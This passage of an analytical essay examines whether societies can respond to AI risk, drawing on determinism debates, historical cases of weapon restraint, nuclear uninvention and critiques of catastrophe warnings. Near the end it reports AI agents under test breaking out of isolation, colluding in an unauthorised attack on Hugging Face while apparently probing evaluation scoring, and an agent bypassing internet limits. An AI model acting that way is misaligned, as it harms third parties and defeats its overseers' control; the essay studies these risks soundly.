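Suppose p0 is 1%, p1 is 10% and r is 90%. (These and the other figures here are invented.) The total risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. An analyst who ignored society's response and reported 10% would overstate the risk by a factor of about five, so Jedlička is right that leaving it out can badly distort a forecast.

However, over half of the remaining 1.9% comes from the one case in ten where no effective response arrives. Even a response that removed the danger completely would leave a total risk of 1%. In general, the response cannot cut p1 by more than a factor of 1/(1 − r), which is ten in this example. Even with a response that worked perfectly, society would need a 99% chance of responding to bring the risk down from 10% to 0.1%.

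Confidence that society will respond can also make a response less likely. A legislator who expects other people to deal with the problem may drop her bill, and a company may put off its safety work for the same reason. If such decisions lower r to 50%, the total risk rises to 5.5%, almost three times the estimate that had reassured people. The ministry in the laboratory example made the same mistake when it cut inspections.

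A response can also do harm. Suppose one in five effective responses is a war or violent revolution that carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, while the rest carry a 1% risk. Then p0 is 4.8% and the total is 5.3%, even though r is still 90%. If violent responses were common enough to push p0 above 10%, the world would be safer with no response. Jedlička's prediction of serious conflict therefore makes it harder to use his work as reassurance.

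Nobody has measured r for AI, and it probably differs between dangers. A slow, visible harm gives people time to organise. In the sudden takeover that Kasirzadeh calls decisive, an AI system would gain resources faster than people could react, and each gain would make the system harder to stop.

### Would the ability to respond last?

The formula treats r as fixed, but Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to think it would fall as AI spreads. Institutions respond to people partly because they depend on them, and gradual disempowerment is largely the loss of that dependence. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, an estimate of r based on the past would be too high for gradual disempowerment.

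The screenwriters show how this could happen. They had bargaining power in 2023 because studios needed scripts. If a studio could get equally good scripts from a machine, a writers' strike would do it little harm. The same applies to more serious resistance. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government with reliable automated forces would not have to worry about that. This weakens Jedlička's objection that Kulveit and colleagues assume an AI-equipped security force could hold off a revolution. The machine-breakers of the nineteenth century are a poor guide here because the authorities they faced still needed workers and troops.

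People may also lose the skills they need to object. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which human deliberation comes to look slow and inefficient, so institutions hand more decisions to AI. With less practice, people become worse at judging those decisions, so handing over even more seems reasonable. A parliament might still have the formal right to reject an AI-written budget even if none of its members could identify its flaws. The argument is theoretical and does not establish how quickly these skills would fade or whether people could relearn them.

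*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a critic of the idea, makes the opposite case. 

People would have years to understand a gradual loss of influence, and everyone would have a strong motive to solve the problem, whereas a sudden takeover might not become obvious until it was too late to stop. They could also use AI to help. Even if machines did all the work, people would own the machines and collect the income, and governments could tax any income that went to the AI systems themselves. For these reasons, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates a future in which everyone loses power even though AI systems work as intended as about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals.

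A slow problem gives society time to respond, but that time helps only if people notice the problem and want to solve it. The same notes describe a possible future in which they do not. People profit from handing over control, adopt beliefs that justify it, and choose AI systems that play down the danger. They take warnings as attacks on their status, and the few who object lose ground to competitors.

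Ownership of AI would protect some people much better than others. Rob Wiblin asked David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, in an interview why human ownership of AI would not be a strong protection. Duvenaud thought it was a great idea to try to set up such protections. But they would have to be set up, because property and taxation depend on a state that enforces them. If the state no longer needs most of its citizens, those without capital have little to bargain with. A small elite might then respond very effectively on its own behalf, and the critic accepts in their notes that this concentration of power is a real risk.

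The history of the British monarchy offers some support to both sides. Customs officers have collected revenue in the monarch's name since the Middle Ages, but the monarch no longer decides how to spend it, so formal authority can outlast real power. During this change, Charles I fought a civil war and was executed, and James II was deposed. These conflicts fit Jedlička's expectation that people who are losing power will fight, but the monarchy lost most of its power anyway.

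### Warnings that defeat themselves

Jedlička notes that a forecast of a technological singularity can defeat itself by provoking action that prevents one. The best-known example of a warning that succeeded in this way is about the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it from a reduction in CFCs to a ban on nearly all production.

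The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. In the 1980s, scientists warned of what would happen if people kept releasing the chemicals that were depleting it, so the absence of a global disaster doesn't show that they exaggerated. Their forecast should be compared with a world that took no action. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated such a world and found that about two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065.

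Successes like this distort the record of past warnings. Suppose scientists issue 20 warnings, all correct about what would happen without action, and governments prevent 18 of the disasters. A historian who counts only disasters will find two and may report that 90% of the warnings were wrong. If the public then discounts the next warning, r falls because the earlier responses worked. The opposite mistake is to credit action for every disaster that did not happen, since some warnings are false alarms. Distinguishing false alarms from prevented disasters requires evidence about the mechanism, such as the measurements that linked chlorine to ozone loss.

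The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that societies can respond to a global danger, but it does not justify discounting the next warning, because governments acted on the ozone layer only after taking scientists' warnings seriously. The response was also slow. The treaty came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and because CFCs stay in the air for decades, the damage continued long afterwards. That delay was tolerable because the ozone layer can repair itself, but the same response would be too late for a danger that becomes irreversible within ten years. CFCs were also easier to give up than a technology that promises a country an advantage over its rivals.

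Some warnings help to bring about what they describe, as the rumour about the bank did. Jedlička points out that people can use visions of AI as world-saving or world-ending to justify speeding up as well as slowing down. A government that hears that AI will soon give its owner overwhelming power may respond by deciding to build it first, which raises the risk.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

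People who trust society to respond often point out that humanity has survived every technological danger so far, including the threat of nuclear war. Jedlička agrees that societies have often corrected course in time, but warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only from the cases that survived it.

If 100 civilisations each faced five deadly dangers, one after another, with an 80% chance of surviving each, about 33 would survive all five. Historians in those 33 would find a perfect record and might decide that their societies were very good at responding, even though the next danger would still have a one in five chance of killing them. If the chance of surviving each danger were 99%, about 95 civilisations would survive, and their historians would find the same record. Because nobody in the other civilisations would be left to write a history, a perfect record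 of avoiding extinction cannot show by itself whether the odds were good.

Smaller disasters are more informative because they leave witnesses. Historians can study famines, epidemics and the collapse of states, and count the failures along with the successes. But their findings are hard to apply to a global catastrophe. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its effects on trade showed. When one ancient state collapsed, others survived and could resettle its land or preserve some of its knowledge, but no state would be left to do so if every country collapsed at once.

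None of this makes r low, but anyone who claims a high r needs evidence about the present danger, such as who is watching for it, what powers they have and how quickly they could act. To build some of this capacity, Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies monitor different parts of society for accumulative risks and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for problems that could spread from one bank to another. For the most advanced AI systems, she proposes central oversight and an international emergency response. She accepts that researchers do not yet know which early signs would show that a society was close to losing its ability to correct itself.

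## Can societies hold back a technology that rivals want?

Governments gave up CFCs partly because no country stood to gain much over its rivals by keeping them. But a state that gives up a weapon may lose a war to a neighbour that keeps it, and a company that holds back a product may lose its customers. People could therefore understand a technology's dangers, have institutions able to deal with them, and still develop it for fear that someone else will.

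Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, based his qualified determinism on this fear. He began his doctorate in a Cornell department known for constructivist research. In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled that people in the department told him determinism was a straw man. In a 2015 article he argued that constructivists and determinists can both be right, depending above all on the scale at which they work. Scholars who study particular inventors and meetings usually find that ideas and personal decisions shaped the result, while those who compare centuries find patterns that nobody seems to have chosen, such as the long rise in the speed of transport.

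Dafoe compares the dispute to an imaginary science of waves. Some researchers explain waves by wind and others by stones falling into the water. Then another notices that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead, but cannot say why. The others would be wrong to dismiss the pattern, although the missing explanation is a weakness.

Dafoe's own explanation for the long patterns is what he calls military–economic adaptationism. He responds to the old saying that technology merely opens a door by arguing that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Every society needs resources and has to keep its neighbours from taking them. Ways of living that leave a society much poorer or weaker than its neighbours therefore tend to disappear, because the neighbours conquer it or it copies them.

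### Guns among rivals

A ruler with no armed rivals can give guns to every peasant, keep them for the palace guard or ban them. A ruler whose neighbours have guns has fewer options, because his army must be able to face theirs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a state without guns has a 30% chance in each generation of fighting a neighbour that has them, and an 80% chance in any such war of being conquered or having to adopt guns. Its chance of remaining without guns through one generation is 76%. A historian studying that generation would find that most of these states still had no guns, each for its own reasons of religion, class or cost. After ten generations, only about 6% of the original states would remain without guns. Dafoe's point about scale is that a historian who explains the first result by local reasons and one who explains the second by military competition can both be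 right. Competition would still leave much undecided, such as who makes the guns and whether the soldiers are conscripts or mercenaries.

Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century. The Japanese already had firearms, but the government gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. The historian David Howell has shown that villagers kept many matchlocks to drive off boar and deer, so Dafoe's claim that the country lost the technology is probably too strong. But the Japanese did largely stop developing guns for war, and for about two centuries no foreign power took advantage of this.

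In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships to open Japan to trade. He demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to use when they wanted a bombardment to stop. Fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration, whose leaders set out to learn everything they could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice was "time limited". Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that the sea had protected Japan. Steamships took much of that protection away. In the example, if distance lowers the chance of war from 30% to 3% per generation, a state has a 78% chance of lasting ten generations without guns.

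Dafoe picked Japan because the outside pressure was unusually easy to see. It is harder to see in most cases, where people copy a richer neighbour or prepare for a war that never comes. He compares this to aircraft design, where engineers can use a wind tunnel to reject a bad wing without crashing a plane. But a constructivist could describe the same preparations as the product of a military ideology. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative, so they may buy a weapon because they believe in it and not because it works. If every purchase counts as adaptation to competition, no evidence could count against Dafoe's theory. Cases where a society declined a useful technology and then visibly lost by it support the theory better.

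The pressure also applies to civilian technology. Dafoe cites the historian Thomas Hughes on Britain, where electricity came from small local power stations that suited the country's preference for local government. This lasted until the First World War made its cost hard to bear, and the country later built a national grid. Ding and Dafoe (2023) suggest in *Engines of power* that general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer have changed war more than any single weapon. If they are right, giving up computers would be far more dangerous for a state than giving up one type of bomb.

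### Choosing early and choosing late

Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects, is harder to escape among rivals. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood what exhaust fumes did, they had built suburbs that depended on cars. A government without rivals could extend the early period by limiting the technology's use while it studied the effects, but a company that waits a year may find that a competitor has already set the standard.

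Collingridge advised choosing technologies that would be easy to correct later. Dafoe discusses another approach, differential technological development, whose supporters want to speed up protective technologies so that they are ready before the dangerous ones. Engineers could have invented the seatbelt before the car, for instance, and spared drivers the decades they spent without it. But someone has to identify two workable paths and foresee where each would lead. Dafoe thinks both tasks are very hard, since anyone who could reliably spot the next workable technology could make a fortune from it.

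Railway gauges show how lock-in can decide between designs. Competition pushed every industrial power to build railways, but it did not determine the distance between the rails. When a British commission compared two gauges in 1845, trains on the broad gauge were faster, but companies had already laid about seven times as much narrow track. An 1846 law therefore made the narrow gauge standard for new lines. The main broad-gauge company kept some of its broad track until 1892, then converted the last stretch in one weekend. Spain and Russia chose wider gauges and still use them.

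Dafoe suspects that scholars often exaggerate lock-in and that the more practical technology would usually have won anyway. Railway gauge is a partial exception because the faster design lost, but its advantage was small. A country locked into canals would have been under far more pressure to change.

### Weapons that states gave up

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology that others had expected. When he described the list in an online discussion, it had about 160 candidates, many of which he said needed further study. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that restraint has been more common than a theory of rational self-interest would predict.

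Some of his cases are delays that nobody intended. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. A Soviet committee stopped an early plan for a national computer network. The weapons in the table are closer to examples of deliberate restraint. Most come from Maas's essay, where he counts South Africa's nuclear programme among those abandoned.

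| Technology | Did rivals want it? | Cost of holding back | How long it lasted | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Yes, abroad | Low until 1853, then high | About two centuries | None |
| Radiological "death dust" | Briefly | Low, because nuclear weapons did more damage | To the present, among the three main powers | None |
| Weather weapons | A little | Low, because results were doubtful | Since a 1977 treaty | No routine inspections |
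| Ten-gigaton bomb | Not seriously | Very low, because smaller bombs could destroy any city | To the present | None |
| American interceptors in space | The Soviet Union also worked on space weapons | Disputed | From 1993 until a new programme in 2025 | By satellite, under a treaty that ended in 2002 |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Low for the United States, which had nuclear weapons | Since 1969 in the United States; the Soviet Union broke its promise | None |
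| South Africa's atomic bombs | Yes, in other regions | Moderate, because outside threats had faded | Since about 1990 | Yes, after the government had dismantled them |

Restraint has lasted longest mostly where states gave up little by it. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but a government that could already destroy any city had little use for it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons but acquired nuclear ones.

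Biological weapons are a harder test. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Without inspections, the treaty failed to stop a rival that wanted the weapons. American officials had suspected the Soviet Union of cheating for years, yet the United States did not resume making biological weapons, probably because it could deter an attack by other means.

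Nuclear weapons are Maas's strongest example of restraint. He counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. South Africa dismantled bombs it had finished, and inspectors checked afterwards. But several of the states that stopped, such as South Korea and Taiwan, had American protection, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The record shows that many governments can hold back even when some of their rivals do not, as long as they have another way to feel safe. It includes no case in which every major power gave up a weapon that all of them thought decisive.

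### What a list of cases can prove

Maas believes that people underestimate how often restraint happens because they forget the weapons that nobody built. They may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even though nobody spent enough on it to find out.

People who collect cases of technological restraint are also likely to make the opposite mistake, which is to count products that failed because they worked poorly. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars after the 1900s partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine. But the batteries of the time were heavy and gave a short range, so the electric car may have been worse for most journeys. If so, its decline is poor evidence that societies can hold back a useful technology.

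Suppose that 120 of the 160 candidates were technologies that did not work or that hardly anyone wanted. That leaves 40 real cases of restraint. If states went ahead with another 360 technologies that were just as attractive, they held back 10% of the time. If 40 more cases of restraint left no record, the share is about 18%. The true share can't be calculated from a list of restraint cases alone, because it also depends on how many comparable technologies went ahead.

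Determinists have a similar problem with their evidence. In *No True Scotland*, Maas argues that they can make their theory impossible to refute by dismissing any society that took a different path as not properly technological. Surviving records are also uneven. In the second century the Kushan people built wooden towers of 400 to 700 feet near modern Peshawar, and lightning eventually burned them down. Historians know far more about the stone buildings of Rome. If uncompetitive technologies left no remains, the theory that only competitive ones last will look stronger than it should.

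Maas would freely include premodern cases and weigh each on its merits. This is reasonable when asking how many paths were open to people. But cases from isolated societies should count for less when asking whether a modern state can hold back a technology its rivals want, since few modern states are as well protected from their rivals as Japan was before steamships.

### Forgetting how to build the bomb

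States that agree to give up a weapon still have to worry that a rival will start making it again. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that building a nuclear bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as physics. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people cannot fully write down, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle. If the last designers died without training successors, later designers would have to go through something like the original invention again. This was an answer to the many people who think nuclear disarmament is hopeless because nobody can erase the physics.

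The two Edinburgh sociologists summarised their evidence in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* When the Americans founded the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb and a sketch with measurements. Soviet scientists were excellent and Stalin gave them every priority, yet they needed four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. The British also took longer, although several of their scientists had worked on the American bomb.

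Part of the four-year Soviet delay came from having to produce plutonium in a country ruined by war, not from a lack of tacit knowledge. Still, the skill is scarce. In 2005 Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, told Slate for *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to service "could all be carried in one bus".

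An American experiment of the 1960s suggests the opposite. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from public information. By 1967 they had a design that experts considered workable. But they did not have to make plutonium or build anything, and when they wanted a test, experienced designers calculated the result for them. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly.

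Disarmament could become safer with time as states lose the skills to build nuclear weapons, because a state that wanted its arsenal back would need years to rebuild it, and others might notice. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) develops this idea by treating a nuclear arsenal as a large system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions that a state would have to dismantle together. But all states would have to lose their skills at about the same rate. A government that secretly kept a few dozen designers at work would have a head start, and inspectors can count warheads more easily than they can check whether designers are training others.

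South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons on its own, but no group of nuclear rivals has yet disarmed together. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in 1995 that the rivalry between India and Pakistan had not yet become a full arms race. Both countries tested nuclear weapons three years later.

### The AI pauses of 2026

Maas warned in 2022 that AI lacks several features that made earlier technologies easier to restrain. A nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, would have taken years of spending before it was useful. AI companies can sell each improved version, and no single institution controls the field.

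Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic thus made its restraint depend on its position in the race, almost exactly as Dafoe's theory predicts.

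Later in the year, however, companies did pause some work. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access, and the company paused all other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

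OpenAI gave up working time while rivals that plainly wanted the technology carried on. Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. But the August pauses lasted only weeks, and the public learned of all of them from the companies themselves. The companies also could not reliably control the systems they held back, which made those systems worse products. A company that gave up a model it could both control and sell would be much stronger evidence against Dafoe.

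Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Unsurprisingly, the companies began with the evaluators, who do little to weaken a company's position against rivals, whereas slowing down alone could weaken it a great deal.

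The US government could make all American companies slow down together, but the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that President Donald Trump had ruled this out. On 29 September he and six technology companies instead signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Inspectors from either country could use such talks to develop ways of checking a future limit, but the two governments had not announced a limit by 7 October.

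### Believing that nobody can stop

People were predicting unstoppable technological change long before these companies existed. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the idea to the American historian Henry Adams, who in the 1900s extrapolated from the growth of coal production. He expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge said that machines would inevitably surpass human intelligence and transform human life. Ten years later he gave competition as another reason, arguing that the advantage of such machines would be so great that people would do anything to build them first.

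Vinge's later argument resembles Dafoe's, but Vinge used it to forecast a particular technology. Competition may explain why states adopt a useful machine that already exists, but it cannot show that an unbuilt one is possible or when it will arrive. Fisher and Severini also point out that believing a technology is inevitable creates pressure to be first. A company that expects its rivals to go ahead whatever it does has little reason to wait.

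How much this belief matters depends on what the rivals want. Suppose two companies each value stopping together at 3, going ahead together at 1, and stopping while the other goes ahead at 0. If going ahead alone is worth 2, each company does better by stopping as long as it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to stop. Inspections that raise this confidence could be enough to hold both back. If going ahead alone is worth 4, each does better by going ahead whatever it expects the other to do, and only a penalty would change that. Amodei and Altman speak as though their companies were in the first position. A company in the second position would have reason to say the same, since it would gain most if the others slowed down and it did not.

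## Are warnings of catastrophe also claims to power?

A company that asks its rivals to slow down may be trying to protect the public, its own lead, or both. Some scholars and campaigners extend this suspicion to warnings of catastrophe in general. In their view, a warning is also a vision of the future in which some people know what is coming and should therefore have the power to prevent it. If the vision is widely accepted, those people gain authority, money and attention, and people who work on other problems lose them. The critics conclude that the public should resist such warnings.

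Critics may believe a warning less because the people who issue it have something to gain. They then need to show that these interests have distorted the estimate of the danger. Critics may also believe the warning as much as before but want to do less about it, because a response would take resources from more urgent problems. In that case, they need to show that resources are being moved and that those resources did more good where they were.

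### Three manifestos about AI

STS scholars who argue that warnings of catastrophe are also claims to power usually start from sociotechnical imaginaries, which are shared, institutionally backed visions of a desirable future. A warning implies such a future too, one in which the right people avert the disaster in time.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, look for such visions by asking the same four questions of one text from each of three groups that disagree about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects that AI systems more capable than people will wipe out humanity, published *The Problem* in 2025. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does to marginalised people, published its research philosophy in 2022.

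| Question | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the future look like? | Extinction, unless governments halt or strictly control development | Growing abundance for everyone | Technology that serves marginalised communities, who may also refuse it |
| Who should shape it? | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs in free markets | The communities affected |
| What is the role of technology? | AI takes over research and escapes human control | It can solve every material problem | It is political, and sometimes the right choice is not to build it |
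| What happens if people ignore the advice? | Catastrophe | Stagnation | Deeper inequality |

Their main finding is that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as almost fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes. They worry that such stories leave lawmakers choosing between extremes, and they see similar assumptions in policy. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the amount of computing used to train a model as a trigger for regulation, as if more computing always meant more danger.

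"Deterministic" is a poor description of MIRI's text. MIRI predicts disaster if companies continue, and asks governments to create an "off switch". Someone who believed that technology follows its own logic would have no reason to ask for one. Molina and Rowland's warning about the ozone layer was conditional in the same way. Oldenburg and Papyshev have a stronger objection when they say that MIRI allows for hardly anything between a global halt and extinction, since a government might reduce the danger by less drastic means.

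They chose the texts for their prominence and accept that three documents give only a snapshot. They also say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the press or some other route. A manifesto may have influenced a law that resembles it, or the law's drafters may have had the same idea independently.

### Essays by two chief executives

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) studies essays by the leaders of two competing AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI published *The Intelligence Age*, about 1,000 words long, in September 2024. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times as long, the following month. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading that examines what a text includes, omits and assumes.

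Barkett finds that Amodei and Altman both distance themselves from hype and then make sweeping predictions. Amodei writes that he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, then imagines AI doubling the human lifespan and curing most mental illness. Both also present AI as the next stage of history. Altman traces history from the Stone Age to an "Intelligence Age", and sums up years of research, investment and rivalry in the words "deep learning worked".

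The two essays mention risks, but the risks don't change their conclusions. Altman answers the worry about lost jobs by pointing out that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. Neither author discusses revenue or competitors, but both describe a future that people could reach only with the help of companies like theirs.

Barkett argues that rivals with such different styles would not write such similar essays unless their companies' position pushed them to. This is plausible, but two essays cannot establish it. Professors and ministers with no stake in an AI company might argue the same way, and Barkett does not compare the essays with any of theirs. The method can also confirm the argument too easily, because a reader can take an author's admitted doubts as excuses and the absence of doubts as prophecy.

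To guard against this, Barkett asks whether an admission narrows the claims that follow it, and concludes that Amodei's opening remarks do not. But Amodei also lists five limits on even a very intelligent system, including the speed of physical experiments and the need for data. Barkett calls this list a real analytical effort, yet treats it mainly as a way of making the predictions look carefully reasoned.

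Barkett does not claim that Altman and Amodei are wrong or that readers believed them. Both essays are mostly about benefits, so the study is stronger evidence that promises can be claims to authority than that warnings can.

### What a text can show about a danger

Close reading of a warning can reveal a missing step in its argument, a number with no source, or an option that nobody discussed, but it cannot measure how likely an AI system is to escape human control.

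Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) come closer to judging the danger itself by reviewing the academic literature on existential risk from AI. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and kept 81 of the 233 entries they found, after removing duplicates and unsuitable papers. At least two of the three read each paper. Many papers treated AI as a rival to humans, moved from existing systems to a vaguely defined general intelligence without much explanation, and calculated probabilities for events that have never happened. Almost none discussed the chips, money, companies and politics that AI depends on.

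Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have compared with the real ones, than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. Their criticism weakens many of the forecasts. But a forecast that ignores material conditions could be wrong in either direction, since a shortage of chips would slow AI down and a surge of investment could speed it up. Showing that the arguments for a danger are poor therefore doesn't establish how large the danger is.

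One paper in their sample, by the philosopher David Thorstad, gives reasons to lower an estimate of the risk. Thorstad disputes the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate, arguing that hardware progress is slowing and that research is producing fewer results for the same effort. If he is right, a sudden takeover is less likely, regardless of who benefits from talking about one. Evidence of faster progress would weaken his argument.

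### Jasanoff on brakes and accelerators

In Harvard's 2024 podcast *Is AI friend or foe?*, Jasanoff discussed AI with the computer scientist Martin Wattenberg and the statistician Susan Murphy. When the host asked what was so scary about AI, Jasanoff replied that, after decades of studying risk, she was struck by how "inexplicit" the threat was. She said people linked AI with extinction but said very little about how AI would cause it. She wondered whether they imagined AI systems taking control of nuclear weapons, or people losing the capacity to think.

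Jasanoff made this remark while comparing the threat with the promises of AI, which people described much more specifically, and she said that the imbalance troubled her. Without that context, the remark could pass for a dismissal of the warning. Wattenberg then recalled the early steam engines. People worried, with good reason, that the engines would explode, but they could hardly have foreseen nuclear weapons or the damage to the ozone layer that came with later industry. He therefore wanted researchers to watch the effects of AI very closely.

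Jasanoff agreed and asked whose job that would be. She said that societies chronically fail to pay for monitoring, and that they invest in speeding technology up but not in slowing it down. In America at least, she said, talk of promise tends to drown out talk of fear. Societies also began spending on waste management much later than on production, and it took disasters such as the nuclear waste around weapons plants to change this. She took seriously the question of whether the whole world could be sleepwalking.

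She doubted that ethics alone would restrain researchers. At a discussion of nanotechnology years earlier, someone had asked for a case in which bioethicists had told researchers to stop, and nobody could name one. She wanted people to ask at the start what kind of society they hoped for, and who would gain or lose from the technology.

Her complaint about pathways gives researchers a reason to work them out, and they have since made some progress. Kulveit and colleagues explained step by step how people might gradually lose influence over the economy and the state. New evidence about loss of control has also come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that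 about 700 of them had joined the attack.

METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. The incident shows that AI agents can cooperate on an attack that nobody authorised. It is not evidence that they could cause human extinction, which would require many further steps, such as resisting every attempt to shut them down and gaining the means to kill people on a vast scale.

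### Who gains from talk of extinction

Müller and Spielkamp argue against such warnings in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms. They take long-term risks seriously but object to longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today. Any probability an analyst gives for extinction is only a personal judgement about something that has never happened. Yet if the analyst multiplies even a 1% chance by an almost unlimited number of future people, the result outweighs any present harm, such as the lack of a hospital or a violation of someone's rights.

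They also think this way of reasoning suits technology companies. If AI remains controllable, the companies lose nothing, and if it doesn't, profits will no longer matter. Meanwhile, a company can look responsible by paying for safety research while avoiding questions about the harm its products already do.

As evidence of influence, Müller and Spielkamp report that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $336 million to AI safety research. A fellowship it funded also placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, more harshly accuses institutes that study the hazards of AI of helping the industry spread speculation about the technology.

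The fellowship shows that people worried about extinction had access to a powerful politician, but it doesn't show what he did differently as a result. Some of their proposals would also have been expensive for companies. Bareis and colleagues describe SB 1047, a California bill, as a product of existential-risk thinking. The bill would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable. Several of those companies opposed it, and the governor later vetoed it.

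The objection to counting unlimited future generations is a good one, but a warning of catastrophe doesn't have to count them. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 800,000 deaths on average. Someone who rejects that figure has to dispute the probability or the use of averages.

Steve Fuller, the sociologist who testified in the Dover trial, attacked the idea of existential risk in a 2016 essay for the think tank IEET. He described a "growing trade" in managing such risks and compared it to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation is meant to make belief in God rational even for someone with serious doubts. Fuller thought the enormous stakes of extinction were distracting people from its low probability in the same way. He believed that humans lack the power to build a weapon that kills everyone and are strong enough to recover from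 their mistakes.

Fuller preferred the approach of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who asked how people would rebuild after a nuclear war that had killed between a quarter and a half of them. Governments would invest in technologies for use after a disaster, and these would be useful even if the disaster never came. Fuller's example is the internet, which he traces to plans for a communication network that could survive a nuclear attack, though its builders also wanted to share scarce computers. He suggested that social scientists present disaster scenarios to experts and lay people and ask what it would be vital to preserve.

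Such preparation could save many lives after a catastrophe that left survivors. It would not help after an extinction, which Fuller rules out by asserting that people could not cause one. His plan would also give money and authority to the people who carried it out, as would most alternatives.

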